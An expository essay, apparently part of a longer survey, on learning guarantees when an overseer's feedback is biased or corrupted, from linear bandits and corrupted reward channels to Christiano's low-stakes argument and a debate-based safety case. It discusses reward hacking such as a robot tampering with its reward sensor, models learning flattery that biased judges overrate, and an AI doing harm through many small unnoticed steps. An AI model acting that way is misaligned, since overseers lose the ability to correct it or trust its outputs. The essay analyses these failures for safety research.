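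A second corollary in the same work does bound regret in the uncorrupted rewards. Its extra term is d^1.5 times the total corruption, which the algorithm doesn't need to know. When d = 100, a bias of 0.01 in every round would add 10 per round to the bound. Rewards there lie between −1 and 1, so the bound would guarantee nothing. For a fixed set of actions and a known limit on the total corruption, *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) reduces the multiplier to √d, which brings the added regret back to 0.1 per round, and shows that the multiplier can't go lower.

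The elimination algorithm of Lattimore and colleagues does not need B as an input, but nobody can work out what its bound guarantees without a figure for B. *Identifying All ε-Best Arms in (Misspecified) Linear Bandits* (2025) considers a learner that must report every action within a set distance of the best, and concludes that features bring no improvement unless the learner has an upper limit on the misspecification. With such a limit, the learner can widen its margins of error by B√d and proceed as before.

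### Errors that are small compared with the gap

The linear term disappears if B is small enough compared with the gap, which is the smallest difference in reward between the best action and any worse one. Zhang, He and colleagues (2023), in *On the Interplay Between Misspecification and Sub-optimality Gap in Linear Contextual Bandits*, put the threshold at roughly the gap divided by √d. Below that threshold, with high probability, their algorithm's total regret is at most of order d²/gap, however long training continues. The algorithm fits its weights only to rounds in which its prediction was still uncertain. The number of such rounds is finite, so the model's errors cannot keep accumulating. Once every prediction is accurate to within the gap, the algorithm stops choosing worse actions.

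Above the threshold, some sets of features force the learner to lose at least the gap in every round, as long as there are fewer rounds than actions. With more rounds than actions, the learner can try every action.

In a simulation with 16 features, B was 0.02 and the gap was about 0.18, so the threshold was about 0.045. Over 10,000 rounds, the selective algorithm accumulated a regret of 236, none of it in the last thousand rounds. A standard algorithm that used all the data accumulated a regret of 405, which was still growing by about 5 per thousand rounds at the end.

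The condition was harder to meet on real data. Zhang and colleagues also had the algorithm tell cats from dogs using 512 image features. The gap is 1, so the threshold is about 0.044. To control the misspecification, they removed every picture for which a linear rule missed the correct value by more than a set limit. With a limit of 0.05, only 4,850 of 25,000 pictures remained. With a limit of 0.5, about 20,800 remained and a linear rule could still separate the two animals, but the algorithm did clearly worse than it did with stricter limits.

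Zhang and colleagues don't discuss overseers, so what follows is an interpretation. In the chatbot example, the gap between the correct and the flattering answer is 0.10. A learner that scores the two answers separately will find the correct one if the overseer's bias stays below 0.05 in either direction. If the learner predicts scores from 100 features, the judged scores must also stay within about 0.01 of a linear rule. So an overseer can be accurate enough to rank the answers but too inaccurate for a system that generalises from the scores. The condition also fails whenever two answers are almost equally good, although confusing them does little harm.

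### Errors that shrink near the best action

*No-Regret Linear Bandits beyond Realizability* (Liu, Yin and Wang, 2023) allows large errors on bad actions. It requires the error on each action to be at most a fraction ρ < 1 of the difference between that action's reward and the best reward. The error on the best action must therefore be zero, and the linear rule still ranks that action first.

The condition turns an added loss into a multiplied one. Let s be the true shortfall of the chosen action and g the shortfall according to the linear rule. The two differ by at most ρs, so

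s ≤ g + ρs, and therefore s ≤ g/(1 − ρ).

With ρ = 0.1, the true loss is at most 11% larger than the loss under the linear rule. Liu, Yin and Wang use this bound to show that unmodified LinUCB has regret of order √T, but their proof requires ρ to be below roughly 1/(8d√(ln T)). They point out that 1/√(ln T) is still 0.19 after a trillion rounds, but with 100 features the full expression is about 0.0002. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) replaces LinUCB with an elimination algorithm and raises the limit on ρ to the order of 1/√d for any number of rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 0.1 with 100 features.

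Applying the condition to an overseer is again an interpretation. It permits serious misjudgement of bad answers as long as the errors shrink to zero near the best one. If ρ = 0.1 and the best answer is worth 0.60, the overseer may be wrong by up to 0.05 about a fabrication worth 0.10, but by only 0.01 about a flattering answer worth 0.50. The flattering answer falls short of the best one by 0.10, so the judge who added 0.15 to flattery was wrong by one and a half times the shortfall. The milder judge, who added 0.05, was wrong by half of it, which keeps the correct answer on top but exceeds the theorem's limit.

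Such an overseer is plausible for tasks such as puzzles, where a good solution is easy to recognise and failures are hard to grade. On work near the limit of the overseer's competence, the errors would probably be largest close to the best answer, where the condition requires them to vanish. For example, a reviewer can confidently reject nonsense but may be unable to tell an excellent research plan from one with a subtle flaw.

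## Feedback that is itself corrupted: what must be known about the bias

A learner with a biased overseer needs a second source of data, or some knowledge of the form the errors take, to do well by the true standard. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) shows how badly a learner can do without either, and which additions help.

### The corrupted reward channel

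In the corrupted-reward model, an agent moves between a finite number of states, such as the rooms of a house. Each state has a true reward between 0 and 1. The agent never sees the true reward, only an observed reward, which a fixed corruption function computes from the state and its true reward. In most states this function may return the true reward unchanged, but in a corrupt state it can return anything. For example, a house robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so that the observed reward there is 1 whatever the true reward is. The model also covers a supervisor whom the agent has deceived. Regret is how much less true reward the agent collects than the best policy for someone who knows the environment.

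The observed reward here is the judged reward of the earlier sections, but its bias is not bounded by B. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that observed and true rewards differ by only a small amount, but rejected this because all their examples violate it. A corrupt state can have the highest observed reward and a true reward of zero.

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves a no-free-lunch theorem. If any true reward function and any corruption function are possible, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half of the largest worst-case regret that any policy can have.

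The proof pairs each environment with its reverse, in which a state with true reward r has true reward 1 − r instead. The corruption function also changes to hide the reversal. If the original function turned 0.2 into an observed 0.9, the new one turns 0.8 into 0.9. The agent observes the same rewards in both environments, so it behaves the same way, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 per round.

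Suppose that over 100 rounds the best policy in the original environment earns 90 and the worst earns 10. In the reverse environment, the worst policy becomes the best and earns 90. An agent that earns 70 in the original earns 30 in the reverse, so its regrets are 20 and 60. The two regrets add up to 80 for any agent, because an agent that earns G in the original has regrets of 90 − G and G − 10. So at least one regret is 40 or more, which is half the regret of the worst policy. Applying this argument to the environment with the widest spread between best and worst policies gives the theorem.

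This is the two-world argument about answers X and Y with the limit on the bias removed. The robot might avoid the shower and bake cakes instead, but for all it knows, the reward for cakes is the corrupt one and the shower really is that good. Everitt and colleagues don't find the theorem surprising, since it allows observed rewards to have no connection with true ones. They take it as a reason to specify the connection.

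### Limits on the number of errors, and ways to cross-check

The basic assumption is that the designers can vouch for some safe states, and that at most q of the other, risky states are corrupt. Further assumptions make the task easy. The agent can reach any state and stay there, and at least half the risky states are worth 0.5 or more.

These conditions aren't enough for an agent that maximises observed reward. In some environments that meet them all, its long-run loss is 1 − 1/n per round, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, it loses 0.99 per round out of a possible 1.

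A more careful agent does no better. It treats observed rewards only as evidence, takes into account that a few states may be corrupt, and maximises expected true reward. Once it has visited every state, it settles on the one with the highest expected true reward. But the same observations could come from an environment with just two corrupt states, in which the chosen state has the lowest true reward and the state that looked worst has the highest. Knowing that an overseer misjudges very few answers is therefore not enough, because the learner may end up giving one of the misjudged answers.

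Everitt and colleagues show that cross-checking helps when an agent can learn about one state while in another, as when the robot asks someone in the kitchen whether showering is a good use of its time. Suppose at most q of the states it observes from are corrupt. The agent can learn the true rewards if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q different states, where a majority vote gives the right answer. The careful agent's regret is then sublinear. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent observes a state's reward only from that state, so the condition fails if any risky state may be corrupt.

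The majority vote works because the corruption depends on where the agent is when it observes a reward, as with a faulty sensor. An overseer who overrates flattery will do so wherever the agent is, so a majority of 2q + 1 such judgements is still wrong. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that a human evaluator's misjudgements probably need different assumptions.

The other remedy, quantilisation, needs no extra data. The agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold, instead of going to the state with the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, and good states are as common as before, the best threshold limits the loss to about 0.06 per round, compared with 0.99 for the other agents. The bound on total regret is still proportional to T.

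In a small simulated grid, one corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and four goal tiles were worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of 0.009. Quantilising agents averaged a true reward between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on the threshold. With only one goal tile, they averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. For a chatbot, the method would work if most highly rated answers were good and only a few were overrated. It would help little with a widespread habit such as flattery, because flattering answers might make up most of those above the threshold.

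### A known label and an unknown shift

Even a large, permanent bias can do limited harm if the learner knows its form. Gaucher, Carpentier and Giraud (2022), in *The price of unfairness in linear bandits with biased feedback*, study evaluators who are prejudiced against a group, such as examiners who give lower marks to a minority. As in any linear bandit, the true reward is a weighted sum of an action's features, but each action also belongs to one of two groups. The evaluator adds a constant ω to the score of every action in one group and subtracts it from the score of every action in the other. The learner knows which group each action is in, but not ω or the weights.

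Suppose a judge favours long answers, with ω = 0.075. True reward is a fixed base plus a fixed amount for each correct fact. The base is 0 and the amount is 0.10, but the learner knows neither.

| Answer | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Long, 4 facts | 0.40 | 0.475 |
| Short, 5 facts | 0.50 | 0.425 |
| Long, 2 facts | 0.20 | 0.275 |

The short answer is the best, but the first long answer has the highest score. The learner cannot work out three unknowns from these two scores, but it can once it also has the third answer's score. The two long answers differ by two facts and by 0.20 in score, so each fact adds 0.10, and a long answer with five facts would score 0.575. The short answer scores 0.15 less than that, so 2ω = 0.15.

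The learner thus has to keep giving an answer already found to be poor. Standard algorithms for linear bandits drop such answers early, can then no longer measure the bias, and can have regret proportional to T. Gaucher and colleagues' algorithm runs a standard elimination procedure inside each group, where the scores rank actions correctly. Separately, it tries the actions that reveal ω with the least loss of reward, corrects the scores, and discards a group once the other is clearly better. If the groups remain too close to separate, it stops measuring the bias and uses the action that looks best.

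The regret over T rounds is of order T^(2/3). If the learner uses n rounds to measure ω, it incurs regret proportional to n, and its estimate is still off by about 1/√n. Acting on that estimate for the remaining rounds can add regret of up to T/√n. The two amounts balance when n is T^(2/3), which is 10,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. Gaucher and colleagues prove that for some sets of actions no algorithm can improve on this rate by more than a small logarithmic factor. When one group is clearly better, the learner detects this early and regret grows only logarithmically. The size of ω doesn't affect the rate, because a large shift is no harder to measure than a small one.

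The bias is identifiable because no weighted sum of the features reproduces the group label. If length were one of the features, the learner could not distinguish a judge's liking for long answers from a real benefit of length. The learner must therefore know in advance that length has no value beyond what the features capture.

Some biases of real judges depend on visible attributes of the answer. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites evidence that language-model judges and reward models favour longer answers, and that fake references and rich formatting sway both human and AI judges. A developer could label answers by length or formatting. A constant shift is less plausible, since a rater may welcome length in an explanation but resent it in a reply to a yes-or-no question. It is also debatable whether length has value of its own. Nobody has the label needed for the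 most worrying bias, which is towards answers that are wrong in ways the rater can't detect.

### A bias that follows past choices

*On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* models a hiring committee that favours people like its own members. Each action is a hire from one group, and the people hired join the committee. The average score of a group's candidates is the group's true value multiplied by a factor that rises with the group's share of past hires.

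Suppose two groups are worth 0.6 and 0.4, and the factor equals each group's share of past hires. If the weaker group has 70% of those hires, it scores 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28, while the stronger group scores 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18. The committee hires again from the weaker group, whose share and score then rise further. UCB, the standard algorithm that LinUCB adapts to features, can get stuck on the worse option in this way early on, and its regret is proportional to T.

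The remedy is an elimination algorithm that hires equally often from every group still under consideration and drops a group only when its score is clearly lower. With equal shares, the bias multiplies every score by nearly the same factor, so the learner can rank the groups without estimating the bias. The two groups then score 0.30 and 0.20, which is the correct order.

Taking turns also shrinks the differences between scores. With ten groups, each has a tenth of the hires, so differences are a tenth of their true size and take about a hundred times as many rounds to detect. Worst-case regret after T rounds is still of order √T, but here it is about ten times the usual bandit rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. Knowing the exact bias would hardly help. A learner could divide each score by the factor that shrank it, but for a group with 1% of the hires this would also multiply the random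 error by 100.

The guarantee requires the same factor for any two groups with equal shares. This assumption lets turn-taking cancel the bias. The algorithm must also know the number of rounds in advance, and there must be enough rounds to far outweigh the committee's initial preferences.

A rater might come to like a style of answer through seeing it often, and a developer could counter this by showing all styles equally often. AI judges could develop a similar bias if developers retrain them on the answers that earlier judges selected. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) cites findings that language models favour their own outputs, and tests whether they also favour models similar to themselves. But similarity to the judge and flattery are fixed properties of an answer. If a judge favours flattery, showing it a flattering answer and a correct one equally often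 would not change its preference.

The same contrast appears when an AI system tries to infer what a person wants from the person's choices. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly picks among options and learns from successes and failures, while the AI sees only the picks. Suppose the user recognizes 90% of successes but mistakes 20% of failures for successes. An option that succeeds half the time then seems to succeed 55% of the time. An unbiased user whose option succeeds 55% of the time behaves identically, so the AI cannot tell which user it is watching.

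An AI can detect confirmation bias, where a user discounts failures of an option they already believe is good, by making a trusted option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user gives the option up, while a biased user keeps choosing it. The test can fail even when the bias is fixed. For example, if users always recognise failures, biased and unbiased users react to them in the same way, so the AI can't distinguish them. The test also requires the AI to control the real outcomes, which a developer usually can't do when an overseer is judging a research plan.

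### Errors that fade

An overseer might also improve with practice. *Learning from Imperfect Human Feedback* (Cheng, Yao and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that gets one pairwise comparison from a user in each round. The user misperceives the difference in value between the two options, and the error in round t is at most a constant times t^(p−1), for some p between 0 and 1. Within that limit, the error can take any form, including a consistent bias in one direction.

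With p = 0.5, the largest possible error in round 10,000 is 1% of what it was at the start. With p = 0.75 it is 10%, and with p = 1 it never shrinks. For a fixed number of features, Cheng and colleagues prove that worst-case regret must be at least of order √T or T^p, whichever is larger. Their algorithm matches this bound up to logarithmic factors. It adjusts its choice a little after each comparison, and takes smaller steps when p is large so that misleading comparisons can't move it far. Errors with p at or below 0.5 therefore don't raise the order of the bound above √T. At p = 0.75, T^p is about 32,000 after a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

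The algorithm needs p as an input. Without it, the developer has to guess the step size, and Cheng and colleagues show that smaller steps, which protect against more corruption, raise the regret when the feedback is accurate.

The case for assuming that errors fade comes from studies of people who refine their preferences as they use a system. It is convincing for someone who tries the restaurants an app recommends, because a bad meal corrects a mistaken expectation. Raters of AI output often get no such correction. Someone who approves an answer with an invented reference and never learns of the mistake has no reason to judge the next answer differently. Turnover would also bring in new raters who make beginners' errors. If the system becomes more persuasive during training, the errors could grow with t.

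### Corruption budgets

The errors in the fading model sum to order T^p over all rounds. Such a total is called a corruption budget. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced it for problems such as click fraud and fake reviews, where most feedback is honest and an adversary alters a small part. The budget C is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change the adversary makes to any action's reward in that round.

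A small amount of corruption can make a standard elimination algorithm fail badly. If the adversary spoils the first few scores of the best action, the algorithm discards it and never tries it again. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) avoids this with an algorithm that never permanently discards an action. It works in periods of increasing length and tries every action at least a few times in each. It bases its choices only on scores from the previous period, so older corrupted scores are no longer used. With A actions, its regret is at most the usual regret for uncorrupted feedback plus a term of order A·C, and it doesn't need to know C. Lykouris and colleagues had already shown that any algorithm with the best possible regret on uncorrupted feedback must lose an amount proportional to C in some cases.

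Whether such a bound is any use for long training depends on how C grows. The judge in the last row of this table is the one who adds 0.15 to every flattering answer:

| Source of error | C after 10,000 rounds | C after 1,000,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faked scores, each off by 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Error of 0.15/√t in round t | about 30 | about 300 |
| Error of 0.15 on 5% of questions | 75 | 7,500 |
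| Error of 0.15 on every question | 1,500 | 150,000 |

In the last two rows, the corruption per round is constant on average, so C is proportional to T. The bound then contains a term proportional to T, so the average regret it allows per round does not shrink. The judge's error counts in full even in rounds when the learner doesn't flatter, because the budget counts the largest change to the feedback for any action.

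Later work has kept the additive form. In *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, Ni and Lai (2026) study pairwise comparisons in which an adversary flips some of the answers. Their bound adds a term proportional to C to the regret of learning from honest feedback. They measure performance only on the worst outcomes. If those are the worst 5%, the corruption term is 20 times as large as it would be for the average outcome. Shi and colleagues' bound includes a limit ω on the raters' total deviation, which is the same kind of budget as C.

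The multiplier on C can be large when the learner generalises from features. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* reduced it to √d for a fixed set of actions. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) gives d√T + dC as the established rate for linear bandits, with a matching lower bound, when the adversary can see the learner's choice before altering the score, much as an overseer reads an answer before marking it. With d = 100 features, a bias of 0.01 in every round would add a term of order 1 per round, which is as large as the rewards.

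A linear term in the bound doesn't always mean linear regret. The milder judge, who adds 0.05 to flattery, has a budget of 500 after 10,000 rounds and 50,000 after a million, although the correct answer still ranks first and the bias floor is zero. The budget measures the size of the errors, not whether they change the ranking, so a developer without information about the ranking has to rely on size alone. Gupta and colleagues can guarantee essentially the same regret as with honest feedback only while the budget C is at most of order √(T/A), where T is the number of rounds and A the number of answers. For two answers, ignoring constants, that is an average error of 0.007 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.0007 over a million.

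## Christiano's low-stakes argument and its assumption of a perfect objective

In a bandit problem, the learner's choice in one round has no effect on the next, but a deployed AI system's decisions do affect later ones, and some bad decisions can't be undone. In 2021 Christiano described a setting in which a regret bound would still be meaningful for such a system. A situation is low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, so that only the system's average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than the time it takes to collect new data and retrain the system.

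The low-stakes condition is demanding because it requires that no AI system anywhere be able to corrupt its own training quickly or seize resources from humans. If one tries, its developers must have time to retrain it before anything irreversible happens. Christiano uses the condition to split alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, into finding a good training objective and preventing catastrophes. The low-stakes setting isolates the first part.

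### The definition and the proof

The system produces one output yₜ in each round t, up to round T. Uₜ(y) is the expected utility of the whole course of events if the system outputs y in round t and is aligned in every later round. The stakes ρ are the largest difference in Uₜ that a single output can make. The latency k is the delay before retraining takes effect, so a decision in round t + k can use all the data up to round t. The goal is a total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned system would achieve.

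Suppose ρ is 1 and k is 100. Ignoring constants, the bound after 10,000 decisions is 10,000, which equals the loss from making the worst possible choice every time, so the bound guarantees nothing. After a million decisions the bound is 10% of the worst case, and after 100 million it is 1%.

Christiano proves the case k = 1 and expects longer delays to work in much the same way. Write y*ₜ for the aligned model's output in round t. The total regret is the utility of being aligned throughout minus the utility actually obtained, or U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T). The proof rests on the equation

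Uₜ₊₁(y*ₜ₊₁) = Uₜ(yₜ),

which holds on average because both sides describe the same course of events: the system outputs yₜ in round t and is aligned from round t + 1 onwards. If the per-round differences are added up, the intermediate terms cancel:

Σ [Uₜ(y*ₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)] = U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T).

For example, suppose being aligned throughout is worth 100. The first output lowers this to 99, the second to 97, and the third matches the aligned output. The per-round losses are 1, 2 and 0, which add up to the total loss of 100 − 97 = 3. Each loss includes all the later consequences of that output.

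Christiano writes the total regret as the utility obtained minus the aligned utility, which would make a loss negative. The sum that follows has the correct sign, so this slip doesn't affect the result.

Each term of the sum is how far the current model falls short of its aligned counterpart in one round, and online learning theory can bound such a sum. Christiano trains the model by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, which repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the loss on recent data. If the loss is convex (roughly, shaped like a single valley) and the comparison model is fixed, SGD has a regret of order ρ√T.

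### Retraining on new cases

Like any regret bound, the argument allows the inputs to change over time. If users start asking new kinds of questions, the low-stakes condition ensures that mistakes do little harm before the developers have retrained the system on those questions, so nobody has to anticipate the difficult cases.

The objective therefore has to be right only for cases that actually come up, which one commentator considered the main attraction of the approach. Another pointed out that the model never has to generalize far beyond familiar cases, but the training signal does. For example, if users start asking about a new drug and the judge overrates reassuring answers, retraining will teach the chatbot to reassure them.

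### A judged utility in place of the true one

In the training step of the proof, Christiano assumes that the overseer can compute the utilities Uₜ(y) exactly and that the training loss is an unbiased estimator of the expected utility of the model's outputs. The loss can therefore contain random error but not systematic bias. The assumption is deliberate, because the argument is meant to show that little else would be missing once someone had a good objective. Buhl and colleagues keep this condition when they restate the bound for their safety case, saying the bound holds "with a perfect training objective".

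Suppose instead that the overseer's scores average Vₜ(y) = Uₜ(y) + bₜ(y), where the bias bₜ(y) is never larger than B in either direction. The cancellation still works, because it involves only true utilities. What fails is the next line, which identifies the sum of true differences with the quantity that SGD keeps small. SGD now limits the sum of Vₜ(y*ₜ) − Vₜ(yₜ). As in the earlier derivation, the two sums can differ by up to 2BT, so

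true regret ≤ O(ρk√T) + 2BT.

With ρ = 1, k = 100 and B = 0.01, and ignoring constants, the two terms are:

| Decisions (T) | ρk√T | 2BT | Sum per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 20,000 | 0.120 |
| 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 0.030 |
| 10,000,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 200,000,000 | 0.021 |

The bias term exceeds the other term after 25 million decisions. Training then can't meet Christiano's goal of a gap that grows more slowly than T, unless the bias shrinks over time or the best output still gets the highest score despite it.

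A developer can reduce B by accepting a larger √T term. Christiano notes elsewhere that the overseer doesn't have to judge every decision, because the regret on a random sample, divided by the sampling fraction, gives the expected regret on all of them. Judging 1% of decisions multiplies the √T term by about ten. Suppose that this leaves time for more careful judgements, which cut B from 0.01 to 0.001. For 100 million decisions, the bound rises from 3 million to 10.2 million, but for 10 billion it falls from 210 million to 120 million.

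### Small decisions and large totals

Low stakes limit the damage from one decision, or from the k decisions made before retraining, but not the damage from a mistake that retraining fails to correct. Christiano illustrates this with an imagined world that has so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If humans there couldn't understand what an AI system was doing, it could still do enormous harm through a thousand small steps.

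If each step destroys a thousandth of what people value, a thousand steps destroy all of it. An accurate overseer would rate the first few steps poorly, and retraining would stop the system from taking more. If the overseer sees nothing wrong with the steps, or slightly prefers them, retraining won't correct the system, however often its developers repeat it.

An overseer who can't recognise the harm in individual outputs may not recognise the accumulated damage either. Suppose each output makes the world 0.01 worse in a way that the overseer misses, so that after 1,000 rounds the loss is 10. Someone who could value the state of the world as a whole would see the decline, even though every choice had looked harmless, and could start looking for the cause. An overseer who missed the total harm too would overvalue the world by 10, while misjudging each comparison between two outputs by only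 0.01. Testing that overseer on single comparisons would therefore suggest that there was no problem.

### Neural networks, a moving target and late feedback

SGD's regret bound requires a convex loss, and a neural network's loss isn't convex. Christiano replies that if SGD fails to find the best model, this hinders aligned and unaligned models alike, so the relevant comparison is with the best model that training can find. Any satisfactory alignment method would have to explain anyway why an aligned model is not much harder to find than an unaligned one, and Christiano thinks this explanation would supply most of what the regret bound needs. He calls this reasoning heuristic, but considers the experiments so far broadly consistent with it.

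A commenter objected that the best model that training can find may be the wrong standard for judging an AI system. Without the system, people would have used something else, such as human workers, who might do better than any model of that type. The system could therefore have small regret against the best learnable model and still do worse than the workers.

The proof also compares the model in round t with an aligned version of that same model, which changes as training proceeds, whereas the usual theorem compares the learner with one fixed policy. These changes must be restricted in some way, because a comparison policy that could change freely every round could predict every coin toss correctly, and no learner could match it. Christiano expects similar methods to give a bound against the best transformed version of the current model. A bound against the single most capable aligned model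 at the end of training would also be enough, although Christiano expects that to be somewhat harder to prove.

These two gaps concern optimisation, while a third concerns the overseer. Christiano concedes that nobody can compute the real utilities, because the best decision may depend on facts that don't come to light for years. Waiting for those facts would make k very large. If they took three years to emerge, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day would make more than a million before learning how the first one turned out. Even then, nobody would have observed Uₜ(y), because it assumes that the system was aligned in every later round, and the observed history includes the system's later mistakes.

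Christiano therefore settles for the weaker goal of doing as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, instead of on every possible sequence of events. This measures performance by somebody's forecasts instead of by what happens, and forecasts can be biased too. If the forecaster always underestimates how much trouble quick software fixes will cause later, the system learns to make them, and its regret by the forecaster's expectations may be close to zero.

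### A thousand wrong answers in a row

In an earlier exchange, Christiano and a questioner disagreed about how to use an online guarantee. The questioner reasoned that if training uses up nearly all the regret a bound allows, little can remain after deployment, whatever inputs arrive. Christiano accepted the logic but called the plan extremely infeasible, since the developer would have to know the exact bound and find every possible mistake during training. He wanted only the direct consequence of the bound, which is good average performance over a long sequence.

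The questioner answered that if a system's regret so far is 1,000 below the bound, its next 1,000 answers could all be wrong. Christiano agreed and proposed running the task 1,001 times, which would probably still be a tiny part of the training. The questioner then worried that the system might make the errors the bound still allowed after deployment, when human feedback could be far too slow for the AI systems that needed it. Christiano agreed that this could happen with any machine-learning system, but was fairly optimistic that a system could learn enough from humans to cope, especially if the questions they were asked could be made very simple.

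The proposal to run the task 1,001 times works only if wrong answers score lower than correct ones. The judge who adds 0.15 to flattery scores a flattering answer above a correct one, so flattery doesn't count against the allowance, and the last answer is as likely to be flattering as the first. The questioner nearly made this point when observing that regret bounds are relative to a class of hypotheses, while people care about the truth. Christiano replied that someone has to argue separately that a member of the class performs well. With a biased overseer, someone also has to argue that this member gets the highest score.

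### Is the low-stakes problem solved?

A later reviewer of Christiano's argument went much further, arguing that existing techniques were already good enough for low-stakes alignment. The reviewer concluded that the problem of finding a good objective was mostly solved, though edge cases ruled out anything like a formal proof. As support, the reviewer noted that many accounts of AI risk now rely on a deceptive system that changes the world abruptly.

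That observation describes what researchers worry about and has little bearing on how accurate overseers are. To support the claim, someone would have to show that training objectives rank outputs correctly, or nearly so, on the tasks people give these systems, including tasks whose results the overseer can't check. Good ratings from the same overseers wouldn't be enough, because a system that has learned their bias also gets good ratings.

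### Asking a mentor when mistakes are irreversible

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2025) drop the low-stakes assumption in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Their learner gets no scores but can ask a mentor what to do. The payoff in each round is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, so the product of the payoffs is the probability of avoiding it in every round. The learner should end up nearly as safe as the mentor while asking in a shrinking share of rounds.

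In general, a learner that asks the mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds will, in the worst case, cause a catastrophe with probability approaching 1, even if the mentor never causes one. The proof divides the possible inputs into many sections, chosen so that advice about one section doesn't help with another. The learner never asks about most sections, so it has to guess there, and about half of its guesses are wrong.

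The positive result assumes that the mentor's policy comes from a class simple enough for ordinary online learning, and that what the mentor does in one case is nearly as safe in a similar case. For example, if a doctor can safely ignore a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, a 3.1 mm spot of the same kind is probably harmless too. On familiar inputs, the algorithm follows a standard online learner, so it rarely disagrees with the mentor. It queries the mentor when an input is too far from every earlier case in which the mentor recommended the proposed action, and this limits the harm from each disagreement.

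If n numbers describe each input, the total regret over T rounds shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), ignoring constants and logarithms. With n = 1 and a million rounds, the regret is about 0.01 and the learner asks roughly 100,000 questions. With n = 10, the regret is about 0.5 and the learner asks roughly 720,000 questions, so the learner is still far from independent.

A total regret that tends to zero is a much stronger guarantee than Christiano's, but it only compares the learner with the mentor. Suppose the mentor avoids catastrophe with probability 0.9999 in each round. Over 10,000 rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 37%, and a learner with no regret has the same chance. Plaut and colleagues recommend using a mentor who is almost always safe, and suggest that if no such mentor exists, perhaps nobody should use AI for that purpose.

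A mentor's errors are less dangerous than a judge's in one respect, because a learner that imitates a mentor has no reason to seek out actions the mentor would overrate. It inherits only the mistakes the mentor actually makes. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe the same asymmetry. A mentor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions ends in disaster, yet the sequence may be too complex for the mentor ever to take by accident.

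*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. In its simplest example, one action leads to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever. Some definitions of regret compare the learner only with what was still possible after its earlier mistakes, so a learner stuck with low reward would count as a success. The paper's definition instead compares the learner with a mentor who acts separately from the same starting point. If the the learner takes the low-reward action and the mentor takes the high-reward one, the learner's regret grows in every later round. But if both take the low-reward action, the learner's regret is zero.

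To do better than the mentor, a learner needs another source of information about what is good. Cohen and Hutter's agent also learns from rewards, and they prove that the value of its policy eventually at least matches the mentor's and may exceed it. Kosoy's *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (2019) bounds regret against the optimal policy. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and must take an optimal action with at least some small probability. An advisor who chooses a safe but second-best action 99% of the time can therefore qualify. The learner acts alone only when every hypothesis it still considers possible implies that the advisor might take the same action, and it works out for itself which safe action is best.

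This removes the advisor's bias towards second-best actions, but only because Kosoy's theorem takes the reward function as given. If a biased overseer supplied that function, the learner would outperform its advisor by the overseer's standard, and the 2BT term would return.

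## The UK AI Security Institute's debate safety case: an error term that grows with time

Christiano's bound of ρk√T holds for a perfect training objective. In 2025, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute sketched how a developer might argue that a system is safe when the objective is imperfect. Most of their argument is a chain of claims about one deployment. A footnote restates it as a regret bound with a second term, ρε′T, where ε′ is the share of the system's outputs that are still wrong after training succeeds.

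### A research agent in an offline datacentre

A safety case splits the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims until each is supported by evidence. It also lists "defeaters", possible facts that would undermine the evidence. The format comes from safety-critical industries, and AI developers are only starting to adopt it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, calls safety cases an aspiration, because the new behaviour that emerges at each level of capability makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues has the structure of a safety case but lacks most of the evidence, and some of its evidence boxes are blank.

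The system is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. A typical task is to decide how a program that operates a computer should cache its context. Buhl and colleagues expect such tasks to take a person 5 to 15 days, not counting the time experiments take to run. Developers send the tasks to a datacentre with no outside connection. The agent may use the machines there freely for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then sends back something like a research paper. The developers reset the datacentre afterwards. A second copy of the system, the oracle, discusses research with the staff but can't run code, and would need its own safety case.

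The developers train the agent by debate, both before and during deployment. Each debate is about one of the agent's actions, for example whether it was the right next step, and the judge is a model that simulates a human. Every k actions, the developers retrain the agent on the results. As a stricter test of the finished paper, a "checker" version of the model debates it several times, and the developers use the paper only if it is judged true every time.

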